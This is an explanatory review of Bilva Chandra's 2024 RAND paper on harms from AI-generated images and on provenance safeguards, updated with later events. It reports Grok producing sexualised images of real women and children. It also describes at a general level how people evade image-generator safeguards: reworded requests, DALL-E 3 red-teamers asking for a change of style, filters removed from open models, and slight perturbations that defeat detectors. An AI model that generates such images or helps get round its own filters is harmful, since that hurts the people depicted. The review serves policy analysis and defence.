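# Bilva Chandra's 2024 RAND paper on AI-generated images and online authenticity

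## The paper, its author and the events of 2022 to early 2024

*Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity* (2024), by Bilva Chandra, is a 20-page policy paper on how the United States government should limit the harm from images generated by artificial intelligence (AI). Chandra mainly argues that no safeguard inside an image generator can reliably stop it from producing harmful images. She therefore recommends that the government make the origin of images visible to viewers and hold technology companies accountable, which she expects to reduce the harm but not end it.

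Chandra starts with the companies that build image generators, which can filter training images, refuse certain requests and block certain results. But filters miss things, users reword their requests to get around them, and anyone can alter a model whose files are public. Harmful images will keep appearing, so she turns to what viewers can know about them and what the law can require of companies. She wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and guidance but does not regulate, to lead work on standards for marking images. Government, industry and civil society would share information in a formal working group. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, would pursue businesses that profit from harmful generators, and Congress would require social media companies to report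 on harmful AI images and show users where images came from.

### Publication and author

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, published Chandra's paper on 13 March 2024 as number PE-A3131-1 in Expert Insights, a series of perspectives on current policy questions. Chandra ran no experiment and collected no data. She draws on journalism, company documents and some academic research, so her factual claims are only as reliable as those sources. Gifts from RAND supporters paid for the work. Todd Helmus of RAND, Doowan Lee of Trust in Media, and Sam Gregory reviewed the paper. When discussing the risks to privacy and free expression, Chandra cites a 2021 article that Gregory co-wrote for the human rights group WITNESS on how people might misuse a technical standard for recording where images come from.

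Bilva Chandra wrote the RAND paper alone. She later wrote a NIST report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), with Jesse Dunietz and Kathleen Roberts.

Before writing the paper, Chandra led work on disinformation, influence operations and election integrity at LinkedIn, and on product safety for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. She wrote the paper as a Technology and Security Policy fellow at RAND. Her fellowship ended in December 2023, and she then became a senior AI policy adviser at NIST.

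Chandra's jobs at OpenAI and NIST both bear on the argument. When she writes that the safeguards on image generators let through images they are meant to block, she is judging a kind of work she had run herself, on one of the products she discusses. That makes her pessimism more interesting than an outsider's would be, although she supports it only with public evidence. The NIST job raises the question of a personal motive, because her first proposal would give the agency the leading part in American standards for marking images, and NIST employed her by the time the paper was published. RAND disclosed the appointment in her author biography. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had also already given NIST much of that task, so a policy writer could easily have built on it without a personal motive.

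Chandra led the synthetic media work of the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, according to the International Journalism Festival's page *Bilva Chandra*. Nextgov reported in *NIST’s new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024) that Elizabeth Kelly, the new institute's first director, wanted it to concentrate on monitoring synthetic content. Chandra has since moved to Google DeepMind, where she leads research on the responsible development of models that generate images, video and simulated worlds. Google DeepMind thanks her in *Create your own worlds* as one of the contributors to Genie 3, a system that turns a text description into an environment the user can explore.

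She has also lowered her expectations of transparency, or at least stated them more cautiously. In an essay for a September 2024 meeting at the University of Virginia, published by Kasra (2024) in *Insights from the Visual Generative AI and Propaganda Convening*, Chandra called transparency about content "just one small part of the puzzle". She doubted that the distinction between synthetic and non-synthetic content would hold up as people rely more on AI tools and make more content that mixes the two. She wanted more effort put into giving people control over their own data and what they see online, and she mentioned digital credentials that could show that a user is human without revealing their identity. Chandra already showed some of this caution in the 2024 paper, but she was much more confident there that information about an image's origin is the right place to begin.

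### From face swaps to open image generators

Fake sexual images circulated online before people could generate images from text prompts. Chandra writes that in 2017 a Reddit user used an open deep-learning library from Google to create and post pornographic images with swapped faces. She says the deepfakes of that period started a more deliberate discussion about whether people could still trust photographs and video.

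In February 2019, an Uber engineer launched ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com, a website that showed realistic faces of people who do not exist. It used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs two neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. One network produces pictures, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The second network's results are used to train the first to make better fakes. This process is closer to a contest than to the collaboration Chandra describes, since each network improves by defeating the other. She thought such a site could be used for scams, because a fraudster could now have a convincing portrait that belonged to nobody. Visitors to the site could not, however, choose what the picture showed.

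Text-to-image diffusion models gave users that choice. During training, software adds Gaussian noise, random variation that follows a bell curve, to a real image in small steps until only noise remains. *Image Generation Models* (2026) compares this process to a sugar cube dispersing in a cup of tea. The model learns to reverse it.

The mathematics is compact. Let $x_0$ be the original image and $\epsilon$ the noise. After $t$ steps the image is a weighted mixture of the two:

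$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The weight $\bar\alpha_t$ starts close to 1, when the picture is nearly clean, and falls towards 0, when it is nearly all noise. The model receives the mixture $x_t$ and the step number $t$, and estimates $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the noise actually added. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the model usually predicts the noise rather than the finished picture. This practice goes back to the denoising diffusion models that Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel presented in 2020.

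To make a new picture, the software starts from random noise with no photograph underneath. The model estimates the noise, the software removes a portion, and the two steps repeat until an image emerges. The image depends on the starting noise and on the patterns the model learned from its training pictures.

A second network, called a text encoder, converts the user's description, such as "a dog on a beach", into a list of numbers. Chandra singles out CLIP, OpenAI's system for relating images to text, as a milestone in this area. At each step of the denoising, layers inside the model compare features of the half-formed picture with features of the description and adjust the picture towards a match. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney all work this way. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, diffusion models train more stably than GANs and produce more varied pictures.

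Nothing in that loop tests whether a picture is true, lawful, or fair to the person it shows. A company that wants such safeguards has to add them by choosing the training pictures carefully, screening requests, or checking each image before the user receives it. As long as the generator runs on the company's own computers, users can try to evade these safeguards but cannot remove them.

The open release of Stable Diffusion in 2022 took that control away. An open model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and alter (Chandra uses the term "open-source"). Anyone with a copy can switch off the filters. They can also fine-tune the model, training it further on a small set of chosen pictures until it is good at producing the material the filters were meant to block. The developer can publish a safer version later but cannot recall existing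 copies.

Chandra's first example is Unstable Diffusion, a large online server whose members ran the model with weaker safeguards to make sexual content. She acknowledges the argument that openness lets more researchers study a model and improve its safety, but concludes that openness in image generation has accelerated harm, especially harm involving sex and consent. She cites cases but does not compare open and closed models, so her evidence supports the claim that open release made abuse easier but does not show how much abuse it added.

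### Intimate images, child abuse material and the Gaza war

Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The category predates AI and includes real private photographs, but AI-generated versions require only an ordinary picture of the victim's face. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children. AI can generate this too, and in December 2023 a Stanford investigation reported confirmed examples in LAION-5B, a public collection of images that developers use to train image generators.

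*Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that nonconsensual intimate media made up 96 percent of all synthetic videos online as of 2019. The figure covers only video and predates the generators Chandra writes about, so it does not describe the still images of 2024. But it shows that political deception, which attracts much of the public worry, was a small part of how people used the technology at the time.

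Political deception features prominently in the paper, and Chandra's first example of it comes from the war in Gaza. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, AI-generated images of the conflict spread widely, some of them photorealistic. They included invented crowds of Israelis marching in support of their government and strange scenes of Gazan children amid explosions. Few were labelled as AI-generated. Chandra takes the account from a *Rolling Stone* article by Miles Klee and Nikki McCann Ramirez, and she gives no count of the images or measure of how many viewers believed them. The episode is good evidence that unlabelled fakes circulated during a war, but she offers no evidence of how far they changed anyone's views of it.

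Chandra has a reason to worry more about pictures than text. In an article for the Bonn Institute, which she cites, Margarida Alpuim and Katja Ehrenberg link images with faster processing in the brain and a greater readiness to believe an accompanying statement. If they are right, a fake photograph can make a caption more believable without proving it. Chandra also claims that people respond more viscerally to images than to text online, but her support for this is weaker. She cites a 2019 item from Northwestern University's Medill School whose title is about consumers' trust in visual search.

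A false picture of the Pentagon on fire briefly went viral in May 2023, and that July the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. When Chandra wrote the paper, officials had begun to ask for marks on AI images, but no law yet required them, and a presidential election was due in November 2024.

### Content authenticity and provenance

Chandra treats all these harms as problems of content authenticity. By this she means that internet users can access open information about an image, such as its origin, context and authorship, whether a person or a machine made it. The term can mislead, because in ordinary speech an authentic picture is a genuine one. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) is closer to the ordinary sense and defines content authentication as determining that content is not synthetic. An AI-generated illustration with a clear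 and accurate label would fail NIST's test but do well on Chandra's, because the viewer knows what it is. An untouched photograph with no record of who took it or where would do badly on Chandra's test.

Provenance is the record of where an image came from and how people changed it. Some of that record can be in the metadata, the information in an image file that accompanies the picture, such as the time, the place and the editing tool. For example, a photographer might take a news photograph of a damaged street, an agency might crop it, and a stranger might later use an AI tool to add smoke. A full provenance record would list the camera, the crop and the added smoke, so viewers could decide how to interpret the image, but they could not tell from the record whether the caption names the right city.

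That kind of information would have been useful to someone looking at the Gaza images. Its value to a victim of NCII is much less clear, because a sexual image can humiliate the person in it even when everyone knows it is fake. Chandra writes that authenticity measures may do less against synthetic NCII, where victims also need legal recourse against the people who make and distribute the images. In her later essay for the Virginia meeting, she wrote more bluntly that by the time provenance could help, creating the image has already done the damage. She also saw a use for the records in such cases, as evidence and to help police identify victims.

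Chandra also hopes that marking a generator's output will deter some abusers from using it. But they could switch to an open model that leaves no mark, and she admits that some tools will stay outside any such scheme. She argues that disclosures on trusted content would still help people decide what to believe, though she concedes that research had not yet settled how authenticity measures affect people's trust in what they see.

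## Harms and the limits of generator safeguards, from March 2024 to now

Chandra names many harms from AI-generated images but does not sort them into a formal list. The grouping in the table below is this report's, and the last column spells out some things she only implies.

| Harm | Chandra's example | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) | Sexual images made with altered open models | The people shown, and sex workers whose pictures developers use for training without consent or pay |
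| Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | Abuse images in a public training collection; models shared on the website CivitAI | Children, including those in the original photographs |
| Disinformation and political propaganda | Unlabelled images of the Gaza war; the Pentagon on fire | Viewers, and the people or groups misrepresented |
| Extremist propaganda | None | Communities that extremists target |
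| Stereotyping | Midjourney's pictures of Mexicans as men in sombreros and of New Delhi as polluted streets | Women, national groups, and people missing from pictures of skilled jobs |
| Scams and deceptive advertising | Realistic portraits of people who do not exist | Consumers |

Chandra writes little about fraud in the 2024 paper. Apart from the invented portraits, she only asks the Federal Trade Commission to study unlabelled AI images in advertising. She had written more about fraud a few months earlier in *Scale, speed and sophistication* (Chandra, 2023), an article on market manipulation, where she expected AI to make deception cheaper, faster and more convincing. Her examples included phone scams that use a cloned voice of the victim's relative, deceptive adverts tailored to narrow audiences, and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). Most of these depend on text or sound, which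 probably explains why she covers fraud so briefly in a paper about images.

Images now play a clearer part in online scams. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (2026), users saw millions of these adverts, billions of times in total, and some adverts used AI-generated or manipulated content to show public figures profiting from an investment. Those totals cover all scam adverts, so they don't show how much AI contributed.

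### Training data

A company's first chance to make a generator safe is before training, when it filters the pictures it scraped from the internet. A strict filter removes ordinary pictures along with harmful ones, which reduces the model's range and quality, but a loose filter leaves harmful pictures in. Chandra adds that developers mostly outsource the labelling of training pictures, which can introduce errors and biases.

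Even a perfect filter would not be enough, because a model can combine concepts from pictures that are harmless on their own. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children at school and of adults in swimwear at the beach may be able to produce a sexualised image of a child. No developer wants to give up either kind of picture, or can simply remove the ability to combine concepts, since people use generators to get scenes that nobody has photographed. Chandra cites no experiment and writes only that such a model "will likely" have this ability, but her reasoning is sound, and it is the best argument in her paper against relying on filtered data.

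The LAION-5B case was a simpler failure, in which the training collection itself contained harmful pictures. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found hundreds of images of confirmed CSAM in the collection, which developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. These were a tiny share of several billion images, and it is unclear from their number how much they changed any model's output. But each one records the abuse of a real child, and anyone who downloaded the pictures for training could have copied it.

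Chandra lists this finding among the dangers of open-source image generation, which is only partly fair. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because it was public. Outsiders cannot check a company's private training data in the same way, so the lack of similar findings about closed models is weak evidence that their data are cleaner.

### Open models

Fine-tuning an open model can undo the effects of its developer's filtering. Chandra's main example besides Unstable Diffusion is CivitAI, a site where users browse thousands of image models. Citing a 2023 investigation by Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media, she writes that people used the site's models to generate pornography and synthetic CSAM. Altering a model takes some skill, but using an altered one takes very little, so when one person shares an altered model, many others can download and use it.

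Open models have become more capable since then. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the image generators available on 1 October 2026, taking their features from developers' documentation without testing them. Alibaba's open model Qwen-Image 2.1 accepts up to ten reference images and lets users edit a chosen part of a picture. To produce a particular person's face with the early open models, users usually had to fine-tune the model on photographs of that person. Reference images can make that step unnecessary. Wu and colleagues point out that when someone runs a model on their own computer, only the licence, the cost of hardware and the law restrain how they use it.

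### Keyword blocks and classifiers

The crudest check on a user's request is a list of forbidden words. A classifier, a program trained to estimate whether a request or picture breaks the rules, can catch a forbidden request that contains none of those words. DALL-E 3, the image generator OpenAI released in 2023, used classifiers on both requests and finished pictures.

Chandra considers classifiers better than word lists but still unreliable. Users can describe a forbidden object's colour and shape in individually harmless words, and the software may then draw something it would have refused to draw by name. Her best evidence is OpenAI's own system card for DALL-E 3, a document on the model's risks and testing. OpenAI's red-teamers, testers who try to make a system misbehave, got around refusals on disinformation by asking for a change of style. They also obtained realistic images of events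 that never happened, and images of public figures. These results show that determined testers could get past a leading company's safeguards, but they don't include a failure rate, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary users succeeded.

Another of Chandra's examples is weaker. She writes that Stable Diffusion blocked words about the human reproductive system to prevent pornography, but the headline of the *MIT Technology Review* article she cites is about Midjourney. The error matters because Midjourney runs its generator as an online service and can enforce a list of blocked words, while anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion can delete such a list.

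The second is the false picture of the Pentagon on fire from May 2023, which Chandra says spread "despite keyword-driven safeguards". Those safeguards failed only if the picture was made with a generator that had them. The headline of the National Public Radio story she cites describes such images as "probably" the work of AI, without identifying a tool. Wu and colleagues, who name a generator only when their source confirms it, name none for this picture. Chandra's preceding sentence is about a word block on Microsoft's Bing image generator, but that block was in the news in October 2023, five months after the Pentagon picture.

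Chandra's 2023 article fits the episode better. In it, she wrote that spam accounts on Twitter spread the picture and briefly shook the stock market. That was a failure of distribution, and no check inside a generator would have fixed it once the picture existed. The market effect is also less certain than she suggests, since Wu and colleagues write only that the picture coincided with a brief dip in share prices.

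Chandra also goes too far in calling it "practically an impossible task" for moderation software to infer context. Language models can now assess a whole conversation, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has told Canada's privacy regulator that it is testing a filter that considers the context of a request. No such filter will be perfect, but a careful company could moderate requests better in 2026 than the word lists of 2023 did.

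### Grok on X, December 2025 to June 2026

The largest documented test of her account involved a closed system, xAI's Grok. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button to the social network X that let users edit any image there with Grok, including other people's photographs. Users soon asked for sexualised versions of pictures of real women and children. When they asked in a public thread, Grok's account posted the result there.

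The fullest official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), published on 11 June after an investigation under the country's privacy law. The companies' safeguards were a policy against such images, filters on requests and results, and lists for recognising known abuse images. Some filters looked for particular words, and users got past them with harmless-sounding ones, as Chandra had described two years earlier. Before the episode, xAI had assessed the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

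The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) provides the most widely quoted estimates. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok's image feature produced from 29 December to 8 January. Software classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million across all the images. In a separate check, partly by hand, the researchers found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies a total of about 23,000. Because that estimate rests on only 101 cases, sampling error alone puts the range at roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

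However, the definition is broad enough to include realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. The researchers also did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so they could not tell how many people had consented or whether a picture was already sexualised. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 CSAM images, which is a stronger claim than the study can support. News organisations put the number of sexualised images at about 1.8 million over almost the same days. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the volume but concluded that both NCII and CSAM were present, which the companies did not deny.

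xAI and X began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January they limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users and blocked that account from sexualising identifiable people, and on 14 January they extended the block to the rest of Grok. There is some evidence that this worked. The nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in over half, 81 percent of them presenting as women, as Computer Weekly reported. By 13 and 14 January the share with people in minimal attire had fallen to nearly 10 percent. The paywall and the public outcry may account for part of that fall, so it does not measure the filters alone.

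The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the companies had broken the law by failing to obtain valid consent from the people shown and by running a service that could make such images. X reported that violations had fallen by about half but did not say from what total. The Commissioner wanted the image tool suspended until the companies showed that their safeguards worked. They refused but accepted annual outside audits, and the Commissioner left the complaint unresolved. That same week, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website, while guides to evading the restrictions circulated openly.

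The episode supports Chandra's points about word filters and late safety work. It fits less well with her emphasis on open models, because xAI controlled Grok throughout and could change it for every user overnight. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada also judged that robust safeguards before launch could probably have prevented the harmful images, which would make the failure largely one of effort. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia went further in lawsuits filed in November 2026, accusing SpaceX, which now owns xAI, of weakening Grok's safeguards on purpose to attract users. No court has ruled on that accusation, and the companies told the Canadian regulator that they never intended Grok to make such images.

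Chandra's claim that generators "cannot entirely prevent" harmful images is therefore true but modest. A safeguard that stopped nine in ten attempts would not entirely prevent such images, but it would still have protected a great many people in January 2026.

### How much abuse material there is

The Grok estimates cover one tool over eleven days. Counting AI-generated CSAM more widely is harder, partly because companies do not always keep the necessary records. X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that by 6 March 2026 it had removed 126 posts with CSAM or NCII after reports from Canadian users. xAI could not reliably give a similar figure for its separate Grok app and website.

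In *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues argue that CSAM should be easier to study than most harms, because it is illegal to possess and a single US organization, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, collects reports of it. Researchers could compare the number of reports, and the success of police in finding abused children, before and after generators became common. They would first need a dependable way to tell synthetic images from photographs. Investigators have the same problem, because trying to trace children who do not exist takes time away from finding real victims.

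Synthetic images can also be linked to earlier abuse. Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, reports one survivor's allegation that Grok generated new illegal images from pictures of her. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has denied knowing of any naked images of minors produced by Grok.

### Realism and political effects

Chandra expected generated images to become more photorealistic and therefore more dangerous, and the generators have since improved. Google's Nano Banana Pro can keep five characters consistent across pictures, and several models can render legible text in many languages or look up real places while composing a scene. Someone can now make a set of fake photographs that seem to confirm one another, or a convincing company notice. Wu and colleagues describe April 2026 tests by Chinese journalists in which image tools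 replaced the portraits, names and dates on identity documents, a kind of forgery that Chandra does not discuss.

Research on how realistic AI-generated images look lags behind the image generators themselves. In a 2022 experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, people told synthetic faces from real ones with accuracy close to chance, and rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy. A 2026 study showed 17 radiologists real and synthetic X-rays. Only 41 percent recognised the ChatGPT-4o images as AI-generated before they learned the study's purpose. Once they knew, they classified those images correctly 75 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues cite both studies but offer no comparable test of the newest models. They also argue that realism is only part of the danger, since people may act on a flawed image if it seems to come from someone with authority.

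Evidence on political fakes is less alarming. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the vote on 28 April. Their detector classed 5.86 percent of the images as deepfakes, a term they use for any AI-generated image, including memes. In a test on images from the same platforms, the detector had correctly identified 99.2 percent of real images but only 77.9 percent of fakes. If those rates held for the collected images, the true share was about 6.6 percent.

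Deepfakes drew 0.52 percent of all views on X in the sample, and politically harmful deepfakes drew 0.12 percent. Just under half of the deepfakes were benign or had nothing to do with politics. Right-leaning accounts shared deepfakes more often than left-leaning ones. The abstract and the main text give different figures for this, and the study's counts support those in the text, 9.24 percent against 3.87 percent. Part of that gap arises because X had both more deepfakes and more right-leaning users. On Bluesky, left-leaning accounts had the slightly higher share.

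One finding by Livernoche and colleagues supports Chandra. Realistic images that imitated news photographs were rare but attracted more views than most other political deepfakes. They conclude that a few credible fakes are a greater threat than many obvious ones. However, they measured views and likes, not whether anyone believed the images. They also left out private messages, where fakes can spread without appearing in public counts.

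Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people overestimated AI's influence on the results of elections in 2024, the year Chandra was most worried about, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Direct measurements are scarce on either side. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to public information, and only nine claimed to measure any impact. All nine were one-off laboratory studies of questions such as whether people could recognise AI content or whether seeing it affected their memory.

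A laboratory study can isolate the effect of one picture on one viewer, but it cannot easily reproduce months of exposure or the friends, loyalties and other news that also influence a vote. Lai and colleagues therefore want researchers to establish how much deception and distrust existed before AI image generators became available, and then to track both over time. Chandra's fear that AI images are reducing public trust is plausible, but without that baseline the effect remains unmeasured.

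## Watermarks, detectors and records of origin, from March 2024 to now

Chandra compares watermarks, hashing, detectors and provenance records as ways of telling viewers where an image came from. She finds each somewhat useful and considers provenance the most promising.

### Watermarks

Chandra uses the Partnership on AI's broad definition of a watermark, which covers visible marks, hidden marks and marks in metadata. But anyone can delete metadata without changing the picture, so "watermark" in this section means only a signal in the image itself.

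A visible watermark may be a logo in the corner, which a user can crop out. An invisible one changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice. The simplest method alters the last binary digit of some pixel values to encode a message. Sturdier methods hide the message in the mathematical form that image compression uses, or in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, as Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig explain in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025). A matching program then looks for the watermark.

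Chandra considers watermarks a useful disclosure but "far from a holistic solution". They have to survive deliberate attacks, many companies have to adopt them, and ordinary users have to understand them. Two months before her paper, Heitzenrater had warned in another RAND publication, *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024), that a scheme designed without regard to its costs and users could damage the trust it was meant to build.

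Outsiders can check an image for a watermark only if the company makes its detection program public, but an attacker can then keep altering the image until the program no longer finds the mark. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend extra protection, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to the public.

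### Hashing

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so matching codes identify exact copies. A perceptual hash summarises how the picture looks, so a resized or compressed copy gets a similar code. Software compares two perceptual hashes and declares a match if the difference is below a set threshold. Raising the threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more pictures that are actually different.

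Hashing works well for material that investigators have already identified. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children shares hashes of confirmed CSAM with technology companies, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism does the same for terrorist content. But someone has to find and classify an image before its hash is useful, so a newly generated image has no entry in any database. Chandra adds that attackers can disguise images and that human reviewers make mistakes.

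Chandra goes too far in writing that hashing "cannot be done well at scale". Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that YouTube's Content ID system already uses hashing to find copyrighted material. The harder job is deciding which images belong in the database. Hashing could also stop a site from hosting the same NCII picture again once a victim has reported it, which a label could not do.

### Detectors

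A detector estimates from an image's features how likely it is that AI made it. Its main advantage is that it needs no help from the company behind the generator. Chandra objects that every improvement in generators or evasion requires a better detector.

Chandra's evidence is a 2023 test in which the investigative group Bellingcat gave real and AI-generated images to AI or Not, a detection tool from the company Optic. The tool classified most kinds of images quite accurately, but it was significantly less accurate on AI images that were both photorealistic and compressed. Social media platforms generally compress uploads, so the tool was weakest on the fakes most likely to deceive people there.

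Detectors have since become less reliable on images from newer generators. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty detectors on ten generators released between December 2022 and May 2026. The best detector available at each generator's release was 99.5 percent accurate on the oldest generators but only 76 percent on the newest, where most of the others did little better than chance. When the researchers altered the images almost invisibly, changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale, every detector's accuracy fell below 2 percent. The researchers were promoting their own method, but that doesn't easily explain the decline on unaltered images.

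They also argue that no detector can tell from the picture alone whether an image is real, because a generator could in principle reproduce a real photograph exactly. Their own program tries to recreate a suspect image with known generators. It certifies the image as authentic only if all of them fail, and otherwise gives no verdict. They set it to wrongly certify at most 1 percent of generated images. This kind of detector makes fewer mistakes, but it can certify fewer photographs as generators improve. Of 3,000 pictures from Reddit, a 2022 generator failed to recreate 1,116, while generators from 2024 failed to recreate only 55 to 79.

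Chandra also objects that a detector leaves users to interpret a probability. How much a warning means depends on how common AI images are. If $p$ is the share of images that are AI-made, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of real images it wrongly flags, then the proportion of flagged images that are AI-made is

$$\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of AI images and wrongly flags 5 percent of real ones. If 100 of 1,000 images are AI-made, it flags 95 AI images and 45 real ones, so about 68 percent of its warnings are right. If only 20 of the 1,000 are AI-made, it flags 19 AI images and 49 real ones, so about 28 percent are right. Someone scrolling through a feed rarely knows what share of its images are AI-made.

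This calculation depends heavily on the false alarm rate. The detector that Livernoche and colleagues used on Canadian election images wrongly flagged only 0.8 percent of real ones. By the same arithmetic, it was right about roughly 87 percent of the images it flagged, which is good enough for estimating totals but risky for accusing an individual photographer.

### How a C2PA record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) was formed in 2021 from two earlier projects, one led by Adobe and the other by Microsoft and the BBC. It publishes an open standard for signed provenance records, which users see as Content Credentials. A record goes through these steps:

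1. A camera, editing program or image generator writes statements about the image, called assertions. Under C2PA guidance, a generator has to state that it created the image and that the source was a trained AI model.
2. The software calculates a cryptographic hash of the image and includes it, which ties the record to that particular file.
3. It gathers the statements into a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. The signed package is called a manifest and usually travels in the file's metadata.
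4. When someone edits the image in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest describing the change and referring to the earlier one.
5. The viewer's software, called a validator, recalculates the hash, checks the signature with a matching public key, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

If everything matches, the viewer knows whose key signed the statements and that nobody has altered them since. The statements may still be false, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) emphasises. According to the C2PA security notes, the standard also doesn't protect against someone removing the entire record.

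Suppose someone makes a photorealistic picture of a collapsed bridge with a generator that follows the standard, then posts it as news. The original file includes a signed record that AI made it. A platform can read this record and label the picture. But if the platform strips the metadata without reading it, viewers see what looks like an ordinary photograph, and any copy they download also lacks the record.

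A fake intimate image can be made with an open model on someone's own computer without a record of origin. If it has none, a validator will find no record, as is the case with most genuine photographs.

Someone can repost a real, camera-signed photograph of a flood with a caption naming the wrong city and year. The photograph still passes every check because the caption is not part of the signed file. If its record of origin includes the date and place and the platform displays them, an attentive viewer can spot the mismatch. If the platform shows only a badge, the valid record may make the false caption more believable.

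### Why Chandra prefers provenance

A signature works equally well however realistic the image is, so provenance does not have to keep up with each new generator. Chandra also likes that platforms can show provenance information beside a picture, so users don't have to run every suspicious image through a detector. Provenance also lets honest photographers show where their pictures came from.

Her claim that provenance is "generally more robust" than detection needs qualifying. She faults detectors because adversaries can evade them, but an adversary can also remove a C2PA record by taking a screenshot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a record as evidence when it is present, but its absence proves nothing. It is strong evidence for someone who wants to prove an image's origin, but almost useless against someone who wants to hide it. Detectors are meant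 to catch people who hide an image's origin, but they now perform badly too.

Chandra concedes several limits. Smaller media companies, for example in the Global South, may not be able to afford the standard. Most social media platforms strip metadata, largely because it can reveal where a photographer was. Repressive governments could use provenance rules to identify journalists and restrict what they publish. She also expects provenance to help victims of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) less.

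She also gives the example of an image made with a generator that uses C2PA and then edited in a program that does not. She writes that the record would show only the original source. But the edit changes the image's hash, so a validator should also detect that the image no longer matches its record, though it could not identify what was changed.

Ideally, Chandra wants users to be able to see provenance everywhere from their phones to news sites, which she expects to be a "Herculean undertaking". She wants at least image generators and social media platforms to share a standard.

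### Adoption by generators and platforms

Even that minimum had not been met in 2025. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 popular image generators, asking each for a picture of a PhD student and a fake photograph of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They inspected the files and the companies' documentation and ran the detection tools they could find. Only 19 of the 50 marked their images in a machine-readable way, and some did so inconsistently. Twelve used metadata, and five of those followed C2PA. Eight used an invisible watermark, including one that also used metadata.

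Nine generators put a visible mark on the picture, but five of these let users remove it or get an unmarked version, sometimes for a fee. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models used machine-readable marks. The researchers found no marks in images from the five heavily downloaded open models they ran through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They may have missed watermarks that have no public detection tool, so the true total could be a little higher.

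Large companies have continued to sign up. Goldman (2025) reported that Google's Pixel 10 phones would support Content Credentials, and C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee. Membership is a poor guide to what users see, however. In October 2025 the online publication Indicator reported that it had published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

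Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 on more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

Many of the failures occurred because platforms did not read every format that image generators used for their AI labels, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Meta's generator wrote an AI notice in ordinary photo metadata, while Google and OpenAI put theirs in C2PA records, using different versions of the standard. LinkedIn read C2PA records but not the ordinary notice, so it recognised all the images from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta. Pinterest read Meta's notice and OpenAI's records but not Google's. Engineers could have fixed this without any new science, but had not.

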